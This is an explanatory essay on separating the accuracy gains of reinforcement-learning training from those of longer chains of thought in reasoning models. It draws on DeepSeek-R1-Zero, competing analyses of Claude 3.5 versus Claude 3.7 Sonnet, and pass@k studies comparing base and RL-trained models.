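# Can the gains from reinforcement learning and the gains from longer reasoning be separated?

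## How reinforcement learning and longer reasoning became linked

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It assigns a probability to each token, a word piece a few characters long, that could come next. It writes an answer by drawing one token, adding it to the text, and repeating. Researchers call a model trained only to predict text a *base model*. Base models solve more problems when prompted to work in steps. The text a model writes before its final answer is its *chain of thought*.

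Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, developers have added a stage of reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards that a computer can check. The model attempts problems with known answers, and training makes the attempts that reach a right answer more likely. Models that have gone through this *RL training* score far higher on mathematics and programming tests than the base models they started from. They also write far longer chains of thought. A developer can pay for more RL training or for longer reasoning, so it matters which of the two raised the scores. Because a single training run introduces both, separating their effects takes further experiments.

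### One step of RL training

The clearest public case is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained from its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, by RL alone, without first training it to imitate worked solutions. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) first described the run. The peer-reviewed account by Guo, Yang and colleagues, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, appeared in *Nature* in September 2025.

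Each step of the run sampled 16 attempts at each of 32 questions, and a program graded all 512 attempts. A mathematics answer earned 1 if it matched the reference answer and 0 if it did not; code had to pass a set of tests. A second reward of equal weight went to attempts that put the reasoning inside prescribed markers, and there was no reward for length.

The procedure then compared each attempt with the other attempts at the same question. It took the attempt's reward r, subtracted the group's mean and divided by the group's standard deviation:

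A = (r − mean) / (standard deviation)

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 keep to the format, so the format reward cancels out. The accuracy rewards then have a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43, which gives each right attempt an advantage A of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update changes the model's parameters to make attempts with positive advantages more probable and the others less probable. To keep training stable, a clip limits how much one update can gain by changing an attempt's probability, and a penalty discourages the model from moving away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek refreshed every 400 steps.

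If all 16 attempts at a question succeed, or all fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from that question. This kind of RL training therefore works on problems that the model already solves some of the time.

### Two curves that rise together

DeepSeek ran 10,400 of these steps. Over the run, the model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a competition for high-school students, rose 62.3 percentage points, from 15.6% to 77.9%. The commentary *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (February 2025) gives the final score as 71.0%.

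Both scores are *pass@1*, the chance that one sampled answer is correct, which DeepSeek estimated for AIME by averaging over 64 samples per question. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. It is always at least as high as pass@1, and it overstates a model's usefulness when nobody can tell which of the k answers is correct. R1, the finished model DeepSeek built after R1-Zero, has a pass@1 of 79.8% and a pass@64 of 90.0% on the same exam.

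Response length rose steadily over the same steps. DeepSeek published it as a plotted curve, and the accompanying text gives the range only as "hundreds to thousands of tokens". The length curve covers the training questions while the accuracy curve covers AIME, so we cannot tell from them how many tokens the model used on AIME when its accuracy was 15.6% or 77.9%.

Reasoning can grow longer during reinforcement learning even when nothing rewards length, because checking a result or abandoning a bad approach takes tokens but raises the chance of ending on the right answer. Suppose half of a model's attempts include a check, and a check lifts the success rate from 20% to 40%. Two thirds of the correct attempts then contain a check, so a procedure that favours correct attempts will also favour checking, and with it length. This requires the base model to check its work sometimes before RL begins.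 Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) conclude from their RL experiments in *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* that base models can already correct errors.

DeepSeek's word counts fit this account. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent over the training run. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

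Guo and colleagues describe the growth in length as "driven only by intrinsic adaptation". The reward did not call for longer answers, but other parts of the set-up probably contributed. At step 8,200 DeepSeek doubled the cap on an attempt's length, from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and length both jumped. The choice of algorithm may also have left room for growth. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, PPO, the older standard method, applies its drift penalty to each token, which can indirectly penalise long answers. PPO does not always hold length down, though. Yeo and colleagues used it with a simple reward of 1 for a correct answer, on two small models that had already been trained to imitate long chains of thought. The chains grew until they hit the 16,000-token window, and training accuracy then fell because many attempts ran out of room before finishing.

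The jump at step 8,200 is the closest the run comes to a change in length alone, because neighbouring steps have had almost the same amount of RL. It is good evidence that a heavily trained model can use extra length, but it doesn't show whether the base model could have.

### Where the link breaks

In other RL runs, accuracy and response length sometimes rise together, as they did at DeepSeek. In *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025), a series of RL runs on open base models, one 7-billion-parameter mathematics model more than tripled its accuracy in 80 iterations while its responses grew from around 300 to over 1,200 tokens. The pattern can also vary by subject. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a model trained to judge other models' answers. Its responses lengthened most on reasoning questions, where accuracy also improved greatly, but barely lengthened on chat and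 got slightly shorter on safety.

However, accuracy can rise without responses getting longer. *Rank-R1* (2025) describes a model that ranks documents for a search engine. The model's reward rose throughout RL training, but its responses did not get noticeably longer. The researchers suggest that ranking is simple enough to need little reasoning, and that their starting model, which had already learned to follow instructions, reasoned fairly well from the start.

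Responses can also get longer without becoming more accurate. In DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, responses grew longer but became repetitive, and there was no meaningful gain on AIME. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) reports an experiment that rewarded length directly. Responses became much longer, but benchmark accuracy stayed about the same.

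A single model's answers do not settle the matter either. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that R1-Zero's wrong responses were notably longer than its right ones, and that in nearly half of the cases examined, responses with self-reflection were no more accurate than those without. This does not show that thinking longer hurts accuracy, because long answers tend to come on the questions a model is likely to get wrong anyway. DeepSeek found that R1 uses fewer than 7,000 thinking tokens on easy competition problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest.

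### The accuracy surface

This suggests treating the amount of RL training and the number of tokens as two separate inputs, even though they usually change together. The *accuracy surface* A(r, t) is a model's accuracy after an amount r of RL training when it uses t tokens per problem. Holding r fixed and varying t gives one model's *accuracy-token curve*. Charts usually draw this curve with tokens on a logarithmic axis, where each doubling takes up the same width, so a straight line means that accuracy changes by a constant number of percentage points per doubling.

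A training run traces a single path over this surface, climbing in both directions at once. The simplest way to see what is missing is to keep four points, with "short" for the base model's own chain length and "long" for the length that the RL-trained model settles on. For R1-Zero on AIME:

| | Short chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 15.6% | ? |
| RL-trained model | ? | 77.9% |

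Invented values can fill the gaps, say 30% for the RL-trained model held to short chains and 20% for the base model somehow brought to long ones. If RL training comes first, it adds 14.4 points at the base model's length (the *matched-length gain*), and longer chains then add another 47.9 (the *added-length gain*). If longer chains come first, they add 4.4 points and RL training adds the other 57.9. The total gain is the same, but RL training accounts for either about a quarter of it or nearly all of it, depending on the order. The 43.5-point difference is the *interaction*, the part of the joint gain that neither change produces by itself.

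The top-right cell, the *base-at-length score*, is the hard one to measure. A token cap can cut an RL-trained model's chains short, but no comparable control makes a base model reason well for 10,000 tokens. A base model that keeps generating may just repeat itself.

### Three ways to match tokens

Since length is the confounder, the obvious remedy is to compare models that spend the same number of tokens. Researchers call such comparisons *token-matched*, but the phrase covers three different procedures. Suppose that a base model averages 1,000 tokens per problem and an RL-trained model 4,000. With invented scores:

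| What is equal | Base model | RL-trained model | RL-trained model's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cap: both may use up to 8,000 tokens | 30% | 60% | +30 points |
| The average: the RL-trained model must get by on 1,000 | 30% | 28% | −2 points |
| The total: four base attempts against one RL-trained attempt | 55% (pass@4) | 60% (pass@1) | +5 points |

These numbers are consistent with one another because each comparison equalizes token use in a different way. An equal cap still lets the RL-trained model use four times as many tokens as the base model. An equal average makes the RL-trained model answer at a length it wasn't trained for. An equal total splits the base model's tokens across separate attempts that can't build on one another, but pass@4 counts a problem as solved if any attempt is correct. Using a majority vote instead would lower the 55% if the correct answer is in the minority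 on some of those problems.

DeepSeek's own evaluation compared R1 with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model without R1's kind of reasoning training. All models ran under a cap of 32,768 tokens. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 averaged 8,793 thinking tokens and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 output tokens and solved 24.7%. Giving GPT-4o 16 attempts per problem and taking the majority answer hardly changed its solve rate, even though 16 attempts at 711 tokens each come to more than 11,000 tokens. On AIME, a vote over 64 attempts raised GPT-4o from 9.3% to 13.4%, compared with 79.8% for R1. These results are evidence against the idea that tokens alone explain R1's lead, at least when the extra tokens come from independent attempts. But GPT-4o is not the base model from which DeepSeek trained R1, so the gap also includes the effects of any other differences between the two models.

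### Three questions under one name

People who ask how much of the progress is "really RL" may want to know any of several things.

They may be asking how much RL training adds at equal tokens. This is A(r, t) − A(0, t), a vertical distance on the surface, which depends on t. In the invented table above, it is 14.4 points for short chains and 57.9 for long ones.

Or they may be asking how much each cause contributed to a past gain, for example how many of the 62.3 points that R1-Zero gained came from RL training and how many from longer reasoning. The answer depends on which cause is added first, unless the interaction between them is zero. The first published splits, for two of Anthropic's Claude models, had this problem.

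A developer deciding where to spend the next dollar needs to know how much more RL or longer reasoning would add to the current model per unit of cost. Past contributions are a poor guide to that. RL training raised R1-Zero's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, yet the last RL stage in building R1, 1,700 further steps on a mixture of reasoning and general tasks, raised its score only from 78.1% to 79.8%. Using more tokens at that point also gave small gains relative to the increase. A majority vote over 64 answers raised R1 from 79.8% to 86.7%, but 64 answers require six doublings of the token total, so each doubling added a little over one point on average.

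A company also pays for RL training only once, while long chains of reasoning cost money on every question. DeepSeek put the RL training of R1-Zero at about 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, not counting the cost of the base model. On those competition problems, R1's thinking alone was about twelve times as long as GPT-4o's output. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI reasoning tests, took R1-Zero and R1 as a sign that spending would shift from training to inference, the running of finished models. Better models need not cost more to use if most of the gain comes from RL training at a fixed length, but if it comes from length, each improvement raises the cost of every answer.

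## Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet: one data set, conflicting splits

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 as one model with two modes. In standard mode it answers straight away, and in *extended thinking* mode it first writes a long chain of thought, which Anthropic trained it to do by reinforcement learning. Users can cap the number of thinking tokens, so they can vary the length of the reasoning while the trained parameters stay the same, which helps separate the effects of length and training.

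Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests of AI models, tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking and under three different thinking caps. It also tested the previous model in the series, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the scores on three tests, from Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet*, a page of results:

| Test | Content | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
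|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 1,324 hard competition problems | 57% | 91% |
| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level multiple-choice science questions | 55% | 79% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 45 problems modelled on the AIME | 8% | 58% |

In August 2025 Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch analyzed Epoch's runs and concluded that RL training and longer thinking had contributed about equally to the gain. In October the philosopher Toby Ord analyzed the same runs and attributed between 63% and 92% of the gain to longer thinking, depending on the test.

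### Gains measured in training compute

Ho and Berg define the *compute-equivalent gain* as how much more pre-training compute an older model would have needed to match a reasoning model's score. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes.

They started with models from a single family, such as OpenAI's GPT series, and collected each model's pre-training compute C and its score p on one test. Through these points they fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens near the bottom and the top of the scale. The simplest sigmoid running from 0% to 100% is

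p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(log C − m)))

where m sets the curve's position and k its steepness. They then took the reasoning model's score and ran the curve backwards to find the compute that would have produced it:

log C = m + (1/k) × ln(p / (1 − p))

Finally they divided this figure by the compute that went into the older model.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten times the compute raises the score of a family of models from 50% to 80%, and another factor of ten raises it to about 94%. A reasoning model built on the 50% model then has a compute-equivalent gain of 10 if it scores 80%, and of 100 if it scores 94%.

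Ho and Berg found a gain of roughly 9 on GPQA Diamond for OpenAI's o1 over GPT-4o. Their estimates for the step from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. They think the reasoning models most likely took less than 20% more training compute than the models they came from, so the extra training is small compared with the gain.

Claude was the only family outside OpenAI's for which they could make the calculation. They had too few data points to fit a good curve for DeepSeek. They also report that DeepSeek-V3 had learned partly from the outputs of an earlier version of R1, which makes it harder to compare V3 with R1.

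Claude 3.7 is the same model with and without extended thinking, so they used it to split the gain. They attributed the gain from 3.5 to 3.7 without extended thinking to training, and the further gain from turning on extended thinking to *test-time scaling*, their term for spending more tokens on an answer. Dividing the total compute-equivalent gain by the gain from training gives the factor due to thinking. The two factors came out roughly equal. Because the factors multiply, an even split of a tenfold gain would be a factor of about 3.2 from each.

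Ho and Berg call their estimates "highly uncertain", partly because they had little data and some of the test problems may have leaked into the models' training text. Their curve also attributes improvements from better pre-training methods to compute, which makes compute look more effective than it is. A given rise in score therefore converts into too small a multiple of compute, so they may have underestimated the gain from reasoning.

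The most important caveat to the split is that Claude 3.7 wrote around 2 to 3 times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even with extended thinking off. Extended thinking then multiplied the output by a further 10 to 20. Epoch AI's prompt, given in its *MATH Level 5*, asks the model to solve the problem step by step. Both models therefore wrote a chain of thought, and the RL-trained one wrote a longer chain, although Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card* describes standard mode as answering more concisely, without showing its work. The step that Ho and Berg count as training includes that extra length.

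### Gains measured at equal tokens

In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (3 October 2025), Toby Ord plotted Claude 3.7's accuracy against token count for each test, with one point for each thinking setting. On MATH level 5, the points lie close to a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and Claude 3.5 falls slightly below the line.

Ord extended the line to the number of tokens that Claude 3.5 used. The vertical gap between the line and Claude 3.5's score there is what he calls the "RL boost", the matched-length gain. The rest of the rise, along the line to Claude 3.7's longest chains, is the added-length gain:

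| Test | Matched-length gain | Added-length gain | Total | Length's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 34 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 24 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 49 points | 92% |

The totals agree with Epoch's published scores to within a point. On MATH level 5, the longest reasoning chains were up to 30 times as long as Claude 3.5's, and Ord points out that every answer then costs 30 times as much. On GPQA Diamond, they were more than 10 times as long.

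The matched-length gains are less certain than the total gains. The Mock AIME has only 45 problems, according to Epoch AI's *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025*, so a gain of 4 points is about two problems. A model that scores 8% on a single run has a standard error of about 4 points, as large as the gain. On MATH level 5, a gain of 6 points is about 80 problems and the standard error is about 1.4 points, so chance in the choice of problems is a much smaller concern.

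A second weakness affects all three tests. Claude 3.7 wrote at least twice as many tokens as Claude 3.5 even in standard mode, so none of its settings matches Claude 3.5's length. Ord estimated its score at that length, 63% on MATH level 5, by extending the line to the left of the data. If Claude 3.7 would have scored 60% or 66% at that length, the matched-length gain would be 3 points or 9, and length's share would be 91% or 74%.

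Ord addresses one version of this problem. A straight line must eventually fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and Claude 3.5 already scores close to 0% on Mock AIME, so he replaced the line with sigmoids. With every sigmoid he fitted, the gain at matched length stayed well below the gain from added length.

### Why the two splits disagree

The two analyses disagree partly because they count different gains as the effect of RL training. Ho and Berg count the whole gain from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 in standard mode, although its output is 2 to 3 times longer. Ord counts only the gain when Claude 3.7 uses the same number of tokens as Claude 3.5. Both analyses add RL training first and longer chains second, so the order cannot explain the disagreement.

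Ord's line for MATH level 5 rises 28 points over a thirtyfold increase in tokens, which is just under five doublings, or about 5.7 points per doubling. Output 2 to 3 times as long therefore adds 6 to 9 points. If those points count as training, as they do for Ho and Berg, the training gain is 12 to 15 points instead of 6, and its share of the 34-point total gain is 34% to 44% instead of 18%. These shares are calculated from Ord's rounded figures, and neither analysis contains them.

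The two splits also use different units. Ord counts percentage points, while Ho and Berg count multiples of compute. On a sigmoid, a point near the top or bottom of the scale takes more compute than a point in the middle, so the two units weight the same gains differently. If Epoch's curve is the simple sigmoid above and Claude 3.5 lies on it, the scores alone are enough to convert Ord's split to multiples of compute, because the steepness k cancels out of the shares. Length's share then rises from 82% to 88% on MATH level 5 and from 63% to 67% on GPQA Diamond, and falls from 92% to 83% on Mock AIME.

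Changing the unit alone doesn't bring the split close to half and half, and on two of the three tests it moves the split further away. With both changes, training's share on MATH level 5 is 25% to 33%. That is still below Ho and Berg's estimate of about half, though their figure is rough and drawn from several tests.

Part of the remaining gap may come from the last step of their calculation, where they divide by the compute that actually went into Claude 3.5. If Claude 3.5 scores higher than the curve predicts for its compute, this division gives a gain above 1 even for a new model with the same score. That surplus would count as a gain from training, because training is the first step.

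### What happens if length comes first

Here are Ord's figures for MATH level 5 in the four-cell table from the previous section:

| | Claude 3.5's chain length | Claude 3.7's longest chains |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 57% | 57% + x |
| Claude 3.7 | 63% (read off the extended line) | 91% |

Here x is the number of points Claude 3.5 would gain if it could use thirty times as many tokens. Neither analysis estimates x. Ord doesn't need it for his split, because he goes down the left column first, which gives 6 points for RL training, and then along the bottom row, which gives 28 for length.

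The other route goes along the top row first. Length then gets x points, and RL training gets the remaining 34 − x. The interaction is 34 − 6 − x, or 28 − x. The values of x below are hypothetical, and the rest is arithmetic:

| x | Length, if it comes first | RL training, if it comes second | RL training's share | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 34 points | 100% | 28 points |
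| 10 points | 10 points | 24 points | 71% | 18 points |
| 28 points | 28 points | 6 points | 18% | 0 points |

The two routes agree only in the last row, where longer chains help Claude 3.5 as much as Claude 3.7 and length's share is 82% either way. With any smaller x, adding length first gives it less than 82%. Ord's order therefore gives length the largest share it can have, unless x is above 28, which would mean RL training had made extra length less useful. On the other tests, length's share could likewise be anywhere from 0% to 63% (GPQA Diamond) or from 0% to 92% (Mock AIME), as x goes from zero to the full added-length gain. Averaging the two orders, as the Shapley method does, would still require a value for x.

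Ord's view of RL suggests that x is small. He writes that RL training teaches a model to use long chains productively, and in a later paper he says it "unlocked the ability" to do so. If Claude 3.5 lacked that ability, thirty times the tokens would have done little for it, and x would be close to zero. The two orders disagree most when x is zero, because one assigns 82% of the gain to length and the other assigns none. So the more firmly one believes that RL unlocked the use of length, the less sense it makes to read 82% as the part of the gain that RL did not cause.

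The figure does make sense as a measure of running costs, which are Ord's concern. Users pay for the extra tokens that produce the 28 points with every answer, whereas the 6 points come at Claude 3.5's token count. But the figure doesn't measure how much of the gain would have been available without RL training.

Measuring x on Claude 3.5 would be difficult. The obvious way to get more reasoning from a model without training it is to ask it to work step by step, and Epoch's prompts for both mathematics tests already do that. The 57% is therefore a score with a chain of thought, of whatever length Claude 3.5 produced.

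### Is Claude 3.5 the base of Claude 3.7?

Both analyses also assume that Claude 3.7 is Claude 3.5 plus reasoning training. Ho and Berg describe this as reading "tea leaves". Their evidence is that Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* (2025), describes the model in standard mode as "an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet". That fits a model that started from Claude 3.5, but it would also fit a new model that replaced Claude 3.5 at the same price.

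The two models differ in training data as well as reasoning training. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* dates the training data of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to April 2024 and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet to November 2024, so Claude 3.7 was trained on about seven more months of text. The dates don't show whether Anthropic added this text by continuing to pre-train the same model, by pre-training a new one, or only through the smaller data sets of the later training stages.

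According to the system card, Anthropic also trained Claude 3.7 on new preference data that taught it to refuse fewer harmless requests. The company tested six snapshots of the model during development, and the earliest had "minimal finetuning", meaning little training after the text-prediction stage. If Anthropic had continued from the finished Claude 3.5, every snapshot would already have had all of Claude 3.5's finetuning. The phrase could mean that the snapshot had little finetuning beyond that, but it fits better with a start from an earlier point, before the final training stages.

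Ord foresaw part of this. He writes that if Claude 3.7's true base was better than Claude 3.5, that "would only help" his main conclusion. His reasoning is sound but incomplete. Suppose newer data alone raised the true base from 57% to 60% on MATH level 5, at the same chain length. RL training would then account for only 3 of the 6 points gained at matched length, and longer chains would account for 28 of the remaining 31 points, or 90%.

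But this assumes that the better base writes chains no longer than Claude 3.5's. Suppose instead that it scores 60% and writes twice as many tokens. Ord's line gives Claude 3.7 about 69% at that length, which makes the matched-length gain about 9 points and the added-length gain about 22. Length's share would then be 72%, down from the 82% he started with, so his conclusion that length accounts for most of the gain would still hold, but by a smaller margin. A better base helps that conclusion only if its score has risen at least as much as the line does over the extra tokens.

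The true base may also have been worse than Claude 3.5, a possibility that Ord's remark doesn't cover. Anthropic could have started from an earlier, less finished model. Claude 3.5 could also have already had some RL training on problems with checkable answers, in which case its score would include gains that belong to RL. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* (2025) describes Claude 3.7 as Anthropic's first model explicitly trained to use more tokens for better performance. Claude 3.5 therefore probably hadn't had full reasoning training, but it could still have had RL that rewarded right answers without encouraging long chains of reasoning.

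If the true starting point scored a hypothetical 47% on MATH level 5 at Claude 3.5's chain length, the matched-length gain would be 16 points instead of 6. The added-length gain would still be 28 points, so length's share of the total gain would fall to 64%.

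## Base models given many attempts at a problem

Researchers can't make Claude 3.5 reason well for thirty times as many tokens, but they can ask it the same question thirty times. Giving a base model the extra tokens as separate attempts and scoring it by pass@k is a rough substitute for the base-at-length score. Researchers mostly run this test on open models, where they can download both the RL-trained model and the exact model it came from, so there is no doubt about the starting model, as there is with Claude 3.7.

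### Where the base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models with their RL-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. For mathematics they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and the RL-trained versions of each from SimpleRL-Zoo. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 16,384 tokens per attempt. For programming and images, the starting models had already learned to follow instructions, and one had also learned long reasoning by imitating DeepSeek-R1.

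They drew n attempts at each problem, usually between 128 and 1,024, and counted the c correct ones. The estimate of pass@k is then

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. If one attempt in 128 is right, pass@16 is 12.5%.

With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the RL-trained models led. The base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts, then moved ahead. On Minerva, one of the mathematics tests, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Two RL-trained models known for strong AIME scores started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models on that exam, but also lost their lead as attempts increased.

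Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves, on 2,000 olympiad-style problems from a collection called Omni-MATH, and tested it at several points in the run:

| RL steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
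| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

RL training produces a large gain on a single attempt and a small loss at 256 attempts. The loss takes hundreds of training steps to appear, and at step 150 the RL-trained model was still a point ahead on MATH-500. Three of the six RL algorithms tested also finished level with the base model or just above it on the Omni-MATH test problems. It is therefore safer to say that the base model catches up than that it overtakes the RL-trained model.

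The two models also solved largely the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. Its RL-trained version solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model did not solve. Yue and colleagues conclude that RL training makes a model more often find solutions it could already find, without adding new ones.

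Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, objected that the training data were too narrow to support a claim about the limits of RL. The Decoder reported that he called MATH and GSM8K, a set of school word problems, "great for controlled ablations" but poor for showing fundamental limits. Yue replied that the study had focused on RL applied directly to base models, and that OpenAI's models probably get further training. The objection applies less to the paper's programming runs, which used other data, but all of the runs were much smaller than commercial ones.

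### An exchange rate between attempts

If RL training mainly raises the odds of a solution that the base model can already find, it should be possible to say how many base attempts one RL-trained attempt is worth. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Base Rollouts to RL Reasoning*, tried to measure this, again with pairs from SimpleRL-Zoo. They studied Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 most closely. A *decoding policy* is a rule for drawing the next token, such as a temperature, which sets how often the model picks less likely tokens. They ran both models under 24 such policies and counted the policies under which the base model's pass@k was at least as high as the RL-trained model's:

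| Attempts by each model | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policies (of 24) where the base model matches or wins | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 13 |
| Base attempts needed, according to the rule below | 2.6 | 4.0 | 6.1 | 9.2 | 13.9 |

The last row comes from the rule they fitted,

N_base ≈ α N_RL^β

Here N_RL is the number of attempts the RL-trained model gets, and N_base is the number the base model needs to reach the same pass@k. The multiplier α is the number of base-model attempts needed to match one RL-trained attempt, and β sets how fast N_base grows with N_RL. For this pair on mathematics, α is 2.64 and β is 0.6. Doubling N_RL therefore multiplies N_base by only about 1.5, and the two are equal at α^(1/(1−β)), or about 11 attempts. That agrees with the counts in the table, even though the rule lets the base model use a different policy from the RL-trained model's default. The paper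 rounds each prediction to 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 attempts.

On GPQA and IFEval, a test of following instructions, β is 1, so the base model needs a constant multiple of the RL-trained model's attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B with a well-chosen policy, that multiple rounds to one, so the base model needs about as many attempts as the RL-trained model.

Sun and colleagues tested the rule by using it to predict the RL-trained model's pass@k from the base model's results. Across four benchmarks and five budgets, the predictions missed by 3.41 percentage points on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.32 to 5.53. The average gap between the two models at the same policy and budget was 8.10 points. But a simpler baseline, "base greedy", did about as well as the rule, with average errors of 3.70 and 3.67 points on the three benchmarks that both cover. The evidence that the base model can reach these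 scores is therefore stronger than the evidence for this particular formula.

The rule breaks down on AIME. With the policy held fixed, the best fit was β = 0, so the rule predicts that two base attempts match any number of RL-trained ones. This worked tolerably up to 16 attempts, where the error was 2.67 points, because both models solved so few problems. When Sun and colleagues went up to 256 attempts, the RL-trained model reached 20.0%, but the rule still gave the base model two attempts, and the error rose to 12.5 points. The base model could do better with more attempts, since its best policy reached 25.0% at 256. The test had only 60 problems, so the difference between 20% and 25% is three problems. A version of the rule with β = 0.6 fits the smaller budgets about equally well.

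Sun and colleagues call their reading "qualified". They attribute much of the gain from RL, under the training recipe they tested, to more efficient sampling of answers that the base model can already reach by searching. They don't claim that the RL-trained model searches internally, and they did not test longer RL training.

Across the 24 policies, the base model produced 123.8 million tokens and the RL-trained model 122.1 million, or about 640 tokens per attempt for each. The comparison is therefore close to token-matched, which is a strength. But RL training had barely changed the length of this model's answers, so the comparison provides little evidence about R1-Zero, whose answers grew much longer.

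### Tasks the base model never solves

The main evidence against this picture comes from longer training. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) found that prolonged RL let a model solve tasks that its base model failed even with many attempts, a result Sun and colleagues acknowledge. Liu, Diao and colleagues suspect that earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered only one subject, such as mathematics, according to Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*.

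Whether base models catch up with RL-trained models could depend on how long the RL training lasts and on the subject. In Yue's run, pass@256 fell over 450 training steps. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) argues that this is only a first stage, in which training concentrates on known solutions, and that prolonged training then explores new ones. Subject could matter because base models have trained on much more mathematics than, say, unusual puzzles. *The Invisible Leash* (2025), which itself finds that current RL mostly preserves the base model's range of solutions, reports the argument that base models catch up only in fields where their earlier training was strong.

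*Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?* (2025) reports a maze experiment in which a base model that handles images and text never solved mazes needing at least five steps and two turns, even with 512 attempts. After RL training, it solved about 10% of two-turn mazes, and the length of path it could manage rose from two steps to about six. Zero successes in 512 attempts makes a chance of success above about 0.6% unlikely, though the chance may not be zero. Since RL can't reinforce a success that never occurs, the model probably learned the skill on easier mazes and applied it to harder ones.

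Training can also make new mathematics problems solvable without raising the total number solved. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. Some that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, but others that it had solved were no longer solved, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. Training only on the hardest group of problems raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult tests. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a similar rise, but its method adds guidance from a teacher model, so the gain isn't due to RL alone.

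Whether the gains from RL and longer reasoning can be separated depends on the task. On the mazes, extra attempts don't help the base model, and any contribution from longer reasoning to the later success depends on RL having come first. On MATH-500, extra attempts bring the base model almost to the RL-trained model's accuracy.

### What a pass@k score counts

Programmers can often pick out the right answer among k attempts by running tests, but on an exam the model has to choose one itself. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that a reasoning model limited to 3,500 thinking tokens had a pass@k of 73% on AIME 2024, where pass@k is the share of problems that at least one of k attempts solves. Three methods of choosing one answer from the same attempts, including a majority vote, got only 40% to 47%.

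Rare successes also count for more when k is large. If a model solves problem i with probability p_i on each attempt, its pass@k is the average of 1 − (1 − p_i)^k over all problems. A problem that the model solves once in 200 attempts on average therefore has an expected score of 0.5% at k = 1 and 72% at k = 256. Some of these successes may be guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed uniformly at random would have a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 attempts, which is about what both of Sun's models scored with that many attempts. With 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues used on AIME 2024, the chance would be 64%.

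Yue and colleagues checked whether lucky guesses could explain the result. They removed AIME problems that the model could occasionally answer without reasoning, and read the correct attempts at the hardest ones left. Leaving aside one ambiguous case, the base model had at least one valid chain of thought for five of six problems, and the RL-trained model for four of six. The samples are small, but they suggest that guessing explains only part of the result. The base models also caught up on the programming tests, which are better evidence because a program almost never passes a full set of tests by luck.

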